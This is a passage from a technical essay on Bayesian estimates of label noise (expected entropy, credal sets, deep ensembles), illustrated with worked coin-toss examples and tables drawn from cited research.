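After two heads, the plug-in estimate of the noise, which is calculated as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities, is 0 bits. The expected entropy is 0.661 bits, because even a fair coin is quite likely to land heads twice.

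After nine heads and one tail, the plug-in estimate can be closer to the true noise than the best guess is. If the true bias is 0.9, the true noise is 0.469 bits, and the best guess of 0.595 bits is too high. The plug-in estimate is exactly right, but only because the observed frequency happens to equal the true bias. When Wolpert and Wolf averaged over all biases with equal weight, the expected entropy had the smaller mean squared error at every sample size, as the proof requires. For some biases and large enough samples, the plug-in estimate's average over repeated datasets was closer to the true noise, but its individual values varied more, which outweighed this advantage in squared error.

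The formula also shows how much the prior matters. Beta(0.1, 0.1) suits someone who expects trick coins that nearly always land the same way, and Beta(10, 10) suits someone who expects coins to be roughly fair. Both priors give even odds for the next toss.

| Prior | Expected entropy before any toss | After nine heads and one tail |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.194 bits | 0.433 bits |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.721 bits | 0.595 bits |
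| Beta(10, 10) | 0.965 bits | 0.924 bits |

All the learners saw the same ten tosses, and each made the best guess from its own belief. Wolpert and Wolf used a flat prior to keep the mathematics simple, and urged readers to choose a prior that suits their problem. A flat prior is also not fully neutral about noise, because with many labels it makes a learner expect nearly the maximum before seeing any data. With K labels and no data, the expected entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K nats, which for 1,000 labels is 9.36 bits out of a possible 9.97.

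### The learner's final prediction

The argument so far assumed that θ* exists. Another version replaces θ* with the prediction the learner would make after seeing unlimited data. This matches the common description of aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would not remove.

Suppose the learner's belief narrows to a single candidate θ∞ as data accumulate. The learner would then predict θ∞, with entropy H(θ∞). It does not yet know which candidate this will be, but its belief about θ∞ is the same as its current belief Q. By the same proof as before, the best guess of H(θ∞) under squared error is E(H(θ)), with θ drawn from Q. This is Proposition 4 in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*.

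A subjectivist can accept this version more easily because its target is the learner's own future prediction rather than an objective probability. However, it requires the learner's belief to converge. If two candidates gave the same probabilities to all the data the learner could ever collect but different predictions for the input in question, the data could never distinguish them, and the belief would not converge to a single θ∞.

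Even when the belief converges, θ∞ need not equal θ*. For example, with a flat prior, the learner that ignores the colour of the red and blue trick coins has a best guess of 0.721 bits for the entropy of its final prediction. If half the training coins are red, that entropy will be 1 bit. A red coin has no noise, so the estimate moves away from the truth.

The two targets agree if the belief converges to the truth. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) proves that, for continuous outcomes, the expected entropy then converges to the entropy of the true distribution. The proof needs an extra assumption because two continuous distributions can be almost identical and still have very different entropies. With a finite set of labels, a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in entropy, so a classifier's expected entropy approaches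 the true noise without this assumption whenever its belief converges to θ*.

### Why the learner should expect no drift

In the table of coin tosses, the expected entropy stayed at 0.721 bits after one head, while the entropy of the mean fell from 1 bit to 0.918. More generally, the changes that new data could make to the learner's best guess of the true noise average to zero when weighted by the probabilities the learner assigns them.

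The rule follows from Bayesian updating. Let D be the data that the learner is about to see. For each possible D, the learner will have an updated belief. If we average these beliefs, weighted by how probable the learner thinks each D is, we get back the current belief. Averaging the entropy over them therefore gives the current expected entropy:

E_D[E(H(θ) | D)] = E(H(θ))

If the learner expected its estimate to fall tomorrow, it would already have a reason to report a lower number today. A sequence whose expected next value, given the values so far, equals its current value is a martingale.

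This explains why the first toss doesn't change the estimate under a flat prior. Heads and tails are symmetric, so they must lead to the same estimate. The two estimates must also average to 0.721 bits, so both equal 0.721 bits. The second toss does change the estimate. The two tosses match with probability 2/3, which gives 0.661 bits, and differ with probability 1/3, which gives 0.842 bits. The average is still 2/3 × 0.661 + 1/3 × 0.842 = 0.721 bits.

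The entropy of the mean, by contrast, is expected to fall from 1 bit to 0.918 after one toss and 0.874 after two, and it would approach 0.721 with unlimited data. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) give the general reason in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. The expected drop in entropy from an observation equals the mutual information between the observation and the unknown quantity, which is never negative. Here the unknown quantity is the next toss, and seeing one toss provides 0.082 bits of information about it. Since the learner expects its noise estimate to stay level, it expects the whole reduction to come from the disagreement term.

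The rule depends on exact Bayesian updating. Fortini and colleagues discuss a similar condition for the predictions themselves, which is that the predicted probability of each label should not be expected to rise or fall. They cite earlier experiments in which TabPFN violated this condition. Such a model doesn't behave exactly as if it were updating a single belief, so we cannot assume that a noise estimate derived from it has no expected drift.

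The rule also applies only to what the learner should expect given its own belief. Someone who knows θ* may correctly predict that the estimate will rise or fall. If the coin is fair, the two tosses match only half the time, so the estimate averages 0.751 bits after two tosses. It averages 0.891 after ten and continues to rise toward the true value of 1. If the coin's bias is 0.9, the estimate averages 0.565 bits after ten tosses and falls toward the true value of 0.469. Averaged over the learner's belief about the bias, these rises and falls cancel.

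For a fair coin, the best guess is also too low after every possible sequence of tosses. Wolpert and Wolf call this an edge effect. No coin is noisier than a fair one, and the belief always gives some weight to less noisy coins, so the average must lie below the maximum. For a coin with two heads, the best guess is always too high because no coin is less noisy.

Wizgall and colleagues show that the estimate stays constant if every candidate has the same noise. This is common in regression, where researchers often assume a known amount of noise around an unknown curve, so learning the curve does not change the estimate. In classification, the noise depends on the same probabilities that the learner is trying to find, so data about the labels usually change the estimate too. An exception is a learner that is sure a coin has two identical faces. Its estimate is 0 bits before the first toss and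 stays there however many heads it sees. If the coin then lands tails, which the learner considered impossible, Bayes' rule gives no new belief to average over.

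## How far the best guess can lie from the true noise

Wimmer and colleagues accept that expected entropy is the learner's best guess of the true noise but object to using it as a measure of noise. They argue that the estimate depends on the learner's epistemic uncertainty and that it does not bound the true noise from above or below. They add that reporting a single number understates the learner's uncertainty.

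The estimate depends on the learner's ignorance as well as on the noise, as an example with two coins shows. The learner knows that the first coin lands heads four times in five, so its noise is H(0.8) = 0.722 bits. The learner knows nothing about the second coin and treats every bias as equally likely, which gives an expected entropy of 0.721 bits. Ranking inputs by expected entropy would therefore place the two coins side by side, even though the learner is certain about the noise in the first and knows very little about the noise in the second.

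### No bound in either direction

The two networks from the earlier example predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A belief that puts half its weight on each prediction has an expected entropy of 0.469 bits, whatever the true probabilities are.

| True label distribution | True noise | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 bits | 0.469 bits too high |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.469 bits | None |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0.531 bits too low |

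The estimate is too high in one case and too low in another, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. The belief in these cases gives no weight to (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), but the estimate can also be too high or too low when the truth is among the candidates. If the candidates differ in entropy, at least one has entropy above the average and at least one has entropy below it, and either could be the truth. For example, under the uniform belief about a coin, the estimate is 0.721 bits, but the true noise could be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

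Both candidates in the two-network belief have the same entropy, so a learner with this belief is certain that the noise is 0.469 bits, even though the candidates disagree strongly about the label and the learner cannot tell which label is more likely.

A Bayesian can reply that a best guess need not be accurate, because it is best only under the learner's own belief, which may be wrong. For this reason, Bickford Smith and colleagues want researchers to check a model against outside data before they trust its uncertainty.

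This reply answers much of the objection. Every estimate from limited data, including an estimate of a coin's bias, depends on what the learner doesn't know, and a point estimate is not normally a bound on anything. The reply doesn't answer the complaint about false knowledge, which concerns how people report the number. When they call an expected entropy of 0.721 bits "aleatoric uncertainty", it looks like a measurement, and readers can't tell from it that the learner has never seen the coin tossed.

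### Reporting a range

A learner with a belief can report a range as well as an average. Under the uniform belief, the central 90% interval for the entropy runs from H(0.025) = 0.17 bits to H(0.475), which rounds to 1.00 bits. The table shows how this interval narrows as a learner who starts from the uniform belief tosses a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, for which the true noise is 0.469 bits.

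| Tosses seen | Expected entropy | Central 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 bits | 0.17 to 1.00 bits |
| 9 heads, 1 tail | 0.595 bits | 0.21 to 0.95 bits |
| 90 heads, 10 tails | 0.486 bits | 0.34 to 0.64 bits |

After ten tosses, the interval still covers about three quarters of the scale, though a reader who saw only the fall from 0.721 to 0.595 bits might think the learner had found out quite a lot about the noise.

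The interval is calculated from the same belief as the average, so it cannot correct for the error if that belief excludes the truth. For the two contradictory networks, every candidate has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the interval shrinks to that single value.

### Ignorance and known chances

Wimmer and colleagues also point out that a uniform belief can describe two very different states of knowledge. Suppose a learner knows that a mint makes coins whose biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The learner should hold the uniform belief about any new coin from the mint, and the expected entropy is 0.721 bits. If someone measured the noise of many of the mint's coins, the average would also approach 0.721 bits.

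Now suppose the learner finds a coin of unknown origin and adopts the uniform belief because it has no reason to favour any bias. The expected entropy is again 0.721 bits, but the learner knows of no population of coins with that average. According to Wimmer and colleagues, a completely ignorant learner can infer only that the noise lies between 0 and 1 bit. They conclude that averaging the entropies makes sense when the learner knows that all biases are equally common, and much less sense when it knows nothing.

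The difference matters when there are many coins. For a thousand coins from the known mint, the errors in the individual estimates mostly cancel, and the average noise will be 0.721 bits, give or take about 0.009. For a thousand coins from an unknown mint, the errors might not cancel, because all the coins could have two heads, and then every estimate would be 0.721 bits too high.

A Bayesian learner can represent this difference with a joint belief about all the coins. With the known mint, the learner gains no information about the other coins by tossing one, but with the unknown mint, a long run of two-headed coins should make the learner expect another. The expected entropy for one coin is the same in both cases because it depends only on the belief about that coin. Wimmer and colleagues are right about this single number, although their point is weaker against Bayesian beliefs in general.

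### How strongly the prior decides

A learner who wants a neutral prior still has to choose which quantity the prior should be flat in. *Neural coding of a natural stimulus ensemble*, which needs entropy estimates to measure the information in nerve signals, compares two flat priors for an event with two outcomes. One is flat in the probability, like our uniform belief, and gives an expected entropy of 0.721 bits. The other is flat in the entropy itself and gives 0.5 bits. This second prior puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1, where entropy changes quickly, and its density falls to zero at a probability of 0.5. Both priors could be said to express ignorance, yet the best guesses they give differ by 0.22 bits.

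With more labels, a flat prior on the probabilities becomes far more opinionated about noise. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, studied the family of Dirichlet priors in which every label has the same parameter β. Setting β = 1 gives the flat prior. Their formulas for the mean and standard deviation of the entropy, before the learner sees any data, give these values:

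| Number of labels | Maximum entropy | Expected entropy | Share of the maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 72% | 0.27 bits |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 2.78 bits | 84% | 0.21 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 6.04 bits | 91% | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 9.36 bits | 94% | 0.025 bits |

With 1,000 labels, a learner who claims to know nothing about the probabilities is almost certain that the noise is between 9.3 and 9.4 bits, because the entropy is a sum of 1,000 small contributions whose random variations largely cancel. As the number of labels K grows, the expected entropy approaches log₂ K − 0.61 bits, and the standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. Other values of β give other expected entropies, but with many labels the spread is always small compared with the full range, so Nemenman and colleagues conclude that "fixing β specifies the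 entropy almost uniquely".

More data reduces the error in the best guess slowly. Suppose one of the 1,000 labels always occurs, so the true noise is 0 bits. The expected entropy falls from 9.36 bits before any data to 9.34 after ten observations, 8.94 after a hundred and 5.67 after a thousand. It falls slowly because the flat prior has the same effect as having already seen every label once. After a thousand observations, the learner still gives the label that always occurs a probability of only about one half and spreads the rest over the 999 labels that never occurred.

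In one test, Nemenman and colleagues generated a distribution over 1,000 labels from the prior with β = 0.02, for which the expected entropy is about 5.1 bits. They then estimated its entropy from samples, using priors with β = 0.001, 0.02 and 1. The estimates from the two mismatched priors were wrong but had very small standard deviations. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) describes the same problem and notes that the prior still strongly influences the entropy estimate at large sample sizes. A 90% interval from a mismatched prior would be narrow and could easily miss the true noise.

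To address this, Nemenman and colleagues mix the priors. As β rises from 0 towards infinity, the expected entropy increases smoothly from 0 to its maximum. Because each β nearly fixes the entropy, one can weight the values of β so that the mixture is almost flat in entropy, then infer from the data which values are plausible. On three distributions over 1,000 labels, the relative error fell to about 10% with as few as 30 samples. The method mainly uses coincidences, or repeats of the same label. Frequent repeats suggest that a few labels have most of the probability and that the entropy is therefore low.

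An image classifier usually gets only one label for each training image, so there is no second label to compare it with. Under any prior that treats the possible labels alike, a single label leaves the expected entropy of the image's label distribution unchanged, for the same reason that the first coin toss did. The classifier can therefore learn about the label noise in one image only from other images, by assuming that similar images have similar label distributions.

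### Errors when the updating is exact

The size of the error depends on the amount of data even when the model and the updating are perfect. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this with a fair coin and a learner with a Beta prior. The learner's model contained the truth, and they could calculate every posterior exactly. They used 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tosses and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. They also ran a version with continuous outcomes from a normal distribution of unknown mean and variance.

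Their experiment measured the error of the disagreement term as an estimate of how far the entropy of the learner's prediction would fall with unlimited data. In these simple models the final prediction equals the truth, so the actual fall is H(p̄) − H(θ*). The error is then

[H(p̄) − E(H(θ))] − [H(p̄) − H(θ*)] = H(θ*) − E(H(θ))

The entropy of the mean cancels, leaving the error of the expected entropy with its sign reversed. The estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore have the same squared error. If the first is 0.1 bits too low, the second is 0.1 bits too high.

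Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the approximation can be coarse with little data and improves with more. Since the updating is exact, they attribute the error to the learner simulating future data poorly when it has seen only a few examples. The next table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for a learner with a flat prior, calculated for their fair coin and for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

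| Tosses seen | Fair coin | Heads nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 10 | 0.13 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 100 | 0.02 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.002 bits | 0.03 bits |

The entropy of a fair coin is easy to estimate after many tosses. Entropy is nearly flat around a heads probability of 0.5, so a small error in the estimated probability hardly affects it. The same error matters much more near 0.9, where even a thousand tosses leave a typical error of 0.03 bits in the entropy.

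In this experiment, the disagreement term was a better estimate of a different quantity, the average information that the next toss would provide about the coin's bias. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why BALD works in active learning, where the next few labels matter more than the distant future. BALD's success there is therefore weak evidence that the matching noise estimate is accurate.

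### Noise as what remains after ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues offer a further argument about what total uncertainty minus epistemic uncertainty ought to mean. It starts from three premises:

1. Before seeing any data, the learner is completely ignorant, so its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum.
2. The two measures share a scale with the same maximum, which is 1 bit for two labels.
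3. Total uncertainty is the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

The aleatoric part is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits at the start, but a fair coin has 1 bit of noise before anyone tosses it. So the three premises cannot all hold if the aleatoric part is the true noise and the true noise is positive, which is their Proposition 5.

Their preferred solution is to weaken the third premise. Total minus epistemic uncertainty would then be at best a lower bound on the true noise. It would start at 0 and rise towards the true value as the learner's ignorance disappeared, while total uncertainty fell towards the same value. They also mention giving the two measures different maxima.

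A Bayesian who uses the entropy identity would reject the first premise. Under the uniform belief, the disagreement term is 0.279 bits, because learning the coin's exact bias would reduce uncertainty about the next toss by only that much on average. The term reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner is sure that the coin has two identical faces but has no idea which face they show, because identifying the coin would then settle the next toss. Wimmer and colleagues think this learner clearly knows more than one with a uniform belief, so they see the disagreement term as a measure of conflict between candidates, not ignorance.

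The dispute is partly about what "epistemic uncertainty" should mean. One side wants to measure how little the learner knows about θ*, and the other how much that ignorance affects the prediction of the next label. A Bayesian also reads the third premise differently, taking all the terms in the identity to describe the learner's belief, so the noise term can be positive at the start but need not equal the true noise.

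The argument also doesn't show that the expected entropy is a lower bound on the true noise. Under the uniform belief, the expected entropy is 0.721 bits, above the 0.469 bits of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Wimmer and colleagues describe how ideal measures would behave, and they do not count the entropy-based measures as ideal when the learner starts from a uniform prior. Still, an estimate that starts at 0 and rises as the learner finds evidence of noise would be useful, and a different way of representing ignorance can provide one.

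### Sets of distributions

A learner can also list the candidates it considers plausible without assigning them weights. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) predict such a list, called a credal set, in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*. They argue that sets may express ignorance better than second-order distributions, because a distribution requires extra assumptions about how plausible each candidate is. The learner can then report the lowest and highest entropy in the set. If the set contains θ*, the true noise lies between them.

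They follow earlier work in measuring epistemic uncertainty as the highest entropy in the learner's set of distributions minus the lowest. If the highest entropy counts as the total uncertainty, the lowest is the part left for noise. A completely ignorant learner includes every distribution in its set. For a coin, its total uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty are both 1 bit, so the noise part is 0. This decomposition satisfies all three of Wimmer and colleagues' premises, with the noise part as a lower bound.

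Löhr and colleagues judge how plausible a candidate is by its relative likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the observed data divided by the highest probability that any candidate gives to them. The learner keeps every candidate whose relative likelihood is at least a threshold α. This requires no prior, but somebody has to choose α.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman et al., 2026) gives a simple example in which a simulated car crosses dangerous squares on a grid. If the car has crossed a square k times without a crash, the plausible crash probabilities run from 0 to 1 − α^(1/k). With the paper's choice of α = 0.15, these limits determine the entropies. The last column gives the expected entropy under a flat prior for comparison.

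| Crossings without a crash | Highest plausible crash probability | Range of entropy | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 to 1 bit | 0.721 bits |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0 to 0.74 bits | 0.408 bits |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0 to 0.44 bits | 0.239 bits |

After one crossing, the range shows that the learner has no useful information about the noise, whereas the expected entropy is 0.721 bits, which looks precise but is too high. The true crash probability in the simulation is 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. After 20 crossings without a crash, which happen by luck about 12% of the time, the set excludes the true probability and the range excludes the true noise.

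A standard theorem in statistics implies that, with enough data, a set with α = 0.15 contains the truth about 95% of the time. Twenty crossings are too few for this to hold here, because the expected number of crashes is only two. With a higher threshold, a set can miss the true distribution and still be almost right about the noise. In an example from the 2025 paper, a fair coin lands heads six times in ten, and α = 0.9 keeps only biases from about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes the true bias of 0.5. The range of entropy still goes up to 0.998 bits, only 0.002 bits below the true noise.

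A set of plausible biases also discards information. A learner who knows that a mint's coins have evenly spread biases can truthfully say that their average noise is 0.721 bits. If the learner reports only the set for a new coin, the noise can be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, the same as for a coin of unknown origin. A learner who knows nothing about a coin's origin but adopts a uniform belief also reports an average of 0.721 bits, and so looks as informed as the learner who knows the mint.

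The 2026 paper notes that the gap between the highest and lowest entropy shrinks when a set moves towards equal probabilities, even if the width of the set stays the same. For biases from 0.7 to 0.9, the entropy ranges from 0.469 to 0.881 bits, but for biases from 0.4 to 0.6 it only ranges from 0.971 to 1 bit. This is a problem if the gap is meant to measure how much the learner knows about the bias, but not if we only want to know the noise, because the noise really is easier to determine near 0.5.

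### Sets built from ensembles

One can turn an ensemble into a set of probability distributions without retraining it. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) take the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each label, and include every distribution within these limits. A stricter method includes only the weighted averages of the members' predictions (their convex hull). The two methods give the same set when there are two labels, but the first can give a larger one when there are more. Finding the highest and lowest entropy in such a set generally requires a numerical search.

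For the networks that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the set contains every probability from 0.1 to 0.9, so the entropy ranges from 0.469 to 1 bit. This covers two of the three possible truths in the first table, including the even split that neither network predicted, but not a true noise of 0 bits.

The four entropy measures always come in the same order:

lowest entropy ≤ mean member entropy ≤ entropy of the mean ≤ highest entropy

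The first step holds because the set contains every member's prediction, so the lowest entropy in the set cannot exceed the members' mean entropy. The second step follows from the entropy identity, and the third holds because the set also contains the average prediction. In this example, the mean member entropy equals the lowest entropy in the set because both members have the same entropy.

According to Hofman and colleagues, a fundamental property of a credal set is that it contains the true label distribution. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls such a set valid, but it assumes validity. This is weaker than assuming that the true distribution is known, but it still needs evidence.

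Löhr and colleagues (2025) measured coverage, meaning how often the predicted set contained the true label distribution, on data where many people had labelled each example. They treated the distribution of people's answers as the truth. One dataset contained photographs of ten kinds of object, and another had pairs of sentences with 100 judgements per pair. Convex hulls of ordinary ensembles had low coverage. Per-label limits from similar ensembles had higher coverage, as expected, because they give larger sets.

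To get wider sets, Löhr and colleagues started each network with a near-certain prediction of one class, using different classes for different networks, and stopped training at different levels of relative likelihood. This raised coverage, but the wider sets ruled out fewer distributions. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a method that needs less compute. In the extreme case, a set that includes every distribution always contains the true one, but its entropy ranges from 0 to the maximum for every input.

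According to Löhr and colleagues, ordinary ensembles give small sets because their members tend to cluster around the model that fits the training data best. Wang and colleagues add that disagreement between networks with different random starting weights mainly reflects the randomness of training. They therefore vary how much each member focuses on the highest-loss examples during training, so that the members also differ in how they would handle a change in the data. If all the members make the same mistake about an input, the set will be narrow and the true noise can lie outside its range.

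## What changes when trained networks replace draws from a belief

The best-guess argument relies on averaging over the learner's belief, so it applies to a deep ensemble only if the members can stand in for draws from that belief. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their own method non-Bayesian, and researchers have argued about the label ever since. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) states that deep ensembles are still hardly accepted as a Bayesian method.

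### The case for treating members as draws

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) defends the Bayesian reading of deep ensembles. Large networks have many weight settings that fit the training data well, grouped in separate regions of weight space called basins. Two networks from the same basin often make similar predictions, so the second adds little to the average. Training from a new random start tends to reach a different basin. The paper therefore argues that a few separately trained networks can approximate the Bayesian average better than many samples from one basin.

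They tested this on a small regression problem where 200 runs of a slow but accurate sampling method gave the Bayesian prediction almost exactly. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that prediction than variational inference, a common approximation that here covered only one basin and was far too confident in the gaps between data points. The ensemble's error shrank quickly as they added networks, while the error of variational inference hardly changed with more samples.

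These results support the averaged prediction p̄. Wilson and Izmailov say that an accurate p̄ does not require samples from the posterior, or even a faithful approximation to it. But an accurate p̄ does not guarantee an accurate mean member entropy. For example, the two contradictory networks from earlier have the same average prediction as the uniform belief about a coin, but their mean member entropy is 0.469 bits, compared with 0.721 bits for the uniform belief.

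Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further and prove that an ensemble can be an exact Bayesian average. They use empirical Bayes, in which the learner chooses the prior using the data. They allow any prior over the network weights and choose one that makes the training data as probable as possible. Such a prior places all its probability on the networks that fit the data best. These networks all give the data the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach a best fit is one such posterior, with probability 1/M on each member.

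The theorem makes the members a posterior in a formal sense, but the best-guess argument requires a belief that the learner would bet on. The theorem's prior has already been fitted to the same data, and it excludes every network that fits even slightly worse than the best. After nine heads and one tail, for example, the learned prior puts all its weight on a bias of 0.9, so the expected entropy equals the plug-in estimate of 0.469 bits, whereas the uniform belief gives 0.595 bits.

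The theorem also does not determine how to weight the best-fitting networks. Any distribution over them makes the data equally probable, so if the networks differ in entropy at a new input, the expected entropy there depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution.

### The case against

Training moves a network toward a best fit, whereas a draw from a posterior usually lies some distance from one. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats the ensemble as an approximation that replaces the posterior with spikes at some of its local peaks. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) describes the members in the same way and adds that they are no longer samples from an approximate posterior. The entropy of a best fit is a plug-in estimate, so mean member entropy is an average of plug-in estimates and omits the uncertainty around each peak.

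Training also gives the posterior's peaks the wrong weights. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, study networks trained by gradient descent from random starting parameters. Each network ends in a local minimum of the loss, and the probability of reaching a particular minimum is the probability that the starting parameters fall in the region that leads to it. A posterior would weight the solutions by how well they explain the data and by their prior probability. Wild and colleagues conclude that the ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

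Suppose there are two kinds of solution, and the posterior gives each a weight of one half. For some input, the first kind predicts (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit, and the second predicts (0.99, 0.01), with an entropy of 0.081 bits. The expected entropy under the posterior is 0.540 bits. But if 80% of random starts lead to the first kind, the mean member entropy approaches 0.816 bits as the ensemble grows. McAfee and Barnes acknowledge that their climate ensembles do not converge to the true posterior even at infinite size.

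Wild and colleagues also study an ensemble that does converge to the posterior. Its members follow the same slope, adjusted for a prior, with random noise added at every step. On real datasets it did not consistently beat the ordinary ensemble. They explain this with a toy loss that has 2,000 minima. When they trained 20 networks on it, 16 each ended up in a minimum that no other network reached, and the added noise only moved each one around within its minimum. With so few networks and so many minima, the two kinds of ensemble look alike. The good predictions of ordinary ensembles are therefore weak evidence that their members are draws from a posterior.

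### Variation from seeds and from data

All members are trained on the same data and differ only in their random seeds, but a learner's ignorance comes partly from having seen one limited sample. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the variation due to seeds and the variation due to the sample using the bootstrap, a standard way to imitate fresh samples. They gave the training examples random weights, retrained with several seeds, and repeated this for many sets of weights.

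Write p(D, s) for the prediction after training on reweighted dataset D with seed s. Let p̄(D) be its average over seeds, and p̄ its average over both seeds and datasets. The total disagreement then splits exactly:

H(p̄) − E(H(p(D, s))) = resampling part + seed part

resampling part = H(p̄) − E(H(p̄(D)))

seed part = E(H(p̄(D))) − E(H(p(D, s)))

The resampling part measures how much predictions differ across reweighted datasets after averaging over seeds. The seed part measures how much predictions differ across seeds on the same reweighted dataset. An ordinary ensemble's disagreement term has the same form as the seed part but uses the original dataset instead of the reweighted ones.

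Jain and Bates also prove that bootstrap disagreement is right in the limit of large samples. With n training examples, the mutual information under the posterior is approximately

(1/2n) Σₖ σₖ²/pₖ nats

where pₖ is the true probability of label k and σₖ²/n is approximately the variance of its fitted value. Bootstrap disagreement has the same leading term, so the ratio of the two approaches 1. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the model contains the truth and that unlimited data would identify its parameters. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions can be tenuous for deep networks.

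They then measured the parts on four classification tasks. Each ratio in the table is the slope of a line fitted to the test inputs.

| Task | Networks per ensemble | Resampling part / seed part | Ordinary ensemble / seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 25 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 10 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, 2 classes) | 25 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
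| AG News (articles, 4 classes) | 25 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Resampling therefore contributed roughly 10% to 40% of the total disagreement. Its share was largest for the skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. Cutting CIFAR-10 to 5% of its size raised the first ratio only to 0.21. A harsher bootstrap, which drops some examples entirely, raised it to 0.24 on the full dataset. The ordinary ensemble ranked the test inputs much as the seed part did, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles capture most of an asymptotically correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

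The theorem assumes that the model has a unique best fit and that training finds it. The dataset alone then determines the prediction, so all the disagreement between trained networks comes from resampling the data and none from the random seed. In the experiments, the seed contributed more than resampling did, which suggests that the networks were far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The proof also applies to the disagreement from resampling, which deep ensembles leave out.

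*Position* reports a larger shortfall on a regression problem with fresh datasets instead of reweighted ones. With 100 training examples, the variance of the predictions over both datasets and seeds averaged 0.041, while deep ensembles gave 0.007. With 500, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004.

All these measurements are of disagreement, so they relate to mean member entropy only through the entropy identity. If the averaged prediction is close to the Bayesian one, as Wilson and Izmailov argue, and the disagreement term is close to its Bayesian counterpart, as Jain and Bates argue, then mean member entropy must be close to the expected entropy. This seems to be the best argument for the standard formula, but it requires both approximations to hold for the same networks and the same input, and the evidence for them comes from different experiments.

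### What more members change

The small size of ensembles causes less error in mean member entropy than in the other two terms. If the seeds are independent, the expected value of (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) is the same for every M, and equals the average entropy of a single network trained by this procedure on this dataset. Even a small ensemble therefore gives an unbiased estimate of that average, with sampling error proportional to 1/√M.

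The entropy of the mean is too low on average because entropy is concave and p̄ fluctuates around its limit. The disagreement term is too low by the same amount. Averaging more predictions usually brings p̄ closer to its limit. The table gives the averages for an ideal ensemble whose members are draws from the uniform belief about a coin.

| Members | Entropy of the mean | Mean member entropy | Disagreement term | Typical sampling error of mean member entropy |
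|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.721 bits | 0.721 bits | 0 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 2 | 0.869 bits | 0.721 bits | 0.148 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 5 | 0.950 bits | 0.721 bits | 0.229 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 10 | 0.976 bits | 0.721 bits | 0.254 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Unlimited | 1 bit | 0.721 bits | 0.279 bits | 0 bits |

With five members, a sampling error of 0.12 bits is large for a single input, but it mostly cancels when averaged over many inputs. McAfee and Barnes found that predictive skill levelled off at around 10 to 20 members, while their measure of disagreement rose with ensemble size.

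Adding members to the ensemble reduces only the sampling noise. The estimate gets closer to the average entropy of a trained network, which can be far from both the expected entropy under the belief and the true aleatoric uncertainty.

### Memorised labels

Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so the true noise is 1 bit. The training set contains n independent labels for each input, and each network is flexible enough to minimize the cross-entropy loss by matching the observed label frequencies. Every member then makes the same prediction at a training input, whatever its seed, so mean member entropy equals the plug-in estimate.

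With one label per input, each network gives that label a probability of 1, and the estimate is 0 bits. With two labels, the estimate is 0 bits if they match and 1 bit if they differ, so it averages 0.5 bits. Four labels can form 16 equally likely sequences. In two, all the labels match and the estimate is 0 bits. In eight, they split three to one and it is 0.811 bits, and in six, they split evenly and it is 1 bit. The estimate therefore averages 0.781 bits.

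The plug-in estimate is too low on average for any number of labels. Let θ̂ be the observed frequencies, which on average equal θ*. The entropy identity works for repeated datasets just as it does for a belief, so

H(θ*) = E(H(θ̂)) + E(KL(θ̂ ‖ θ*))

The shortfall is therefore the average divergence between the observed frequencies and the truth. For small deviations,

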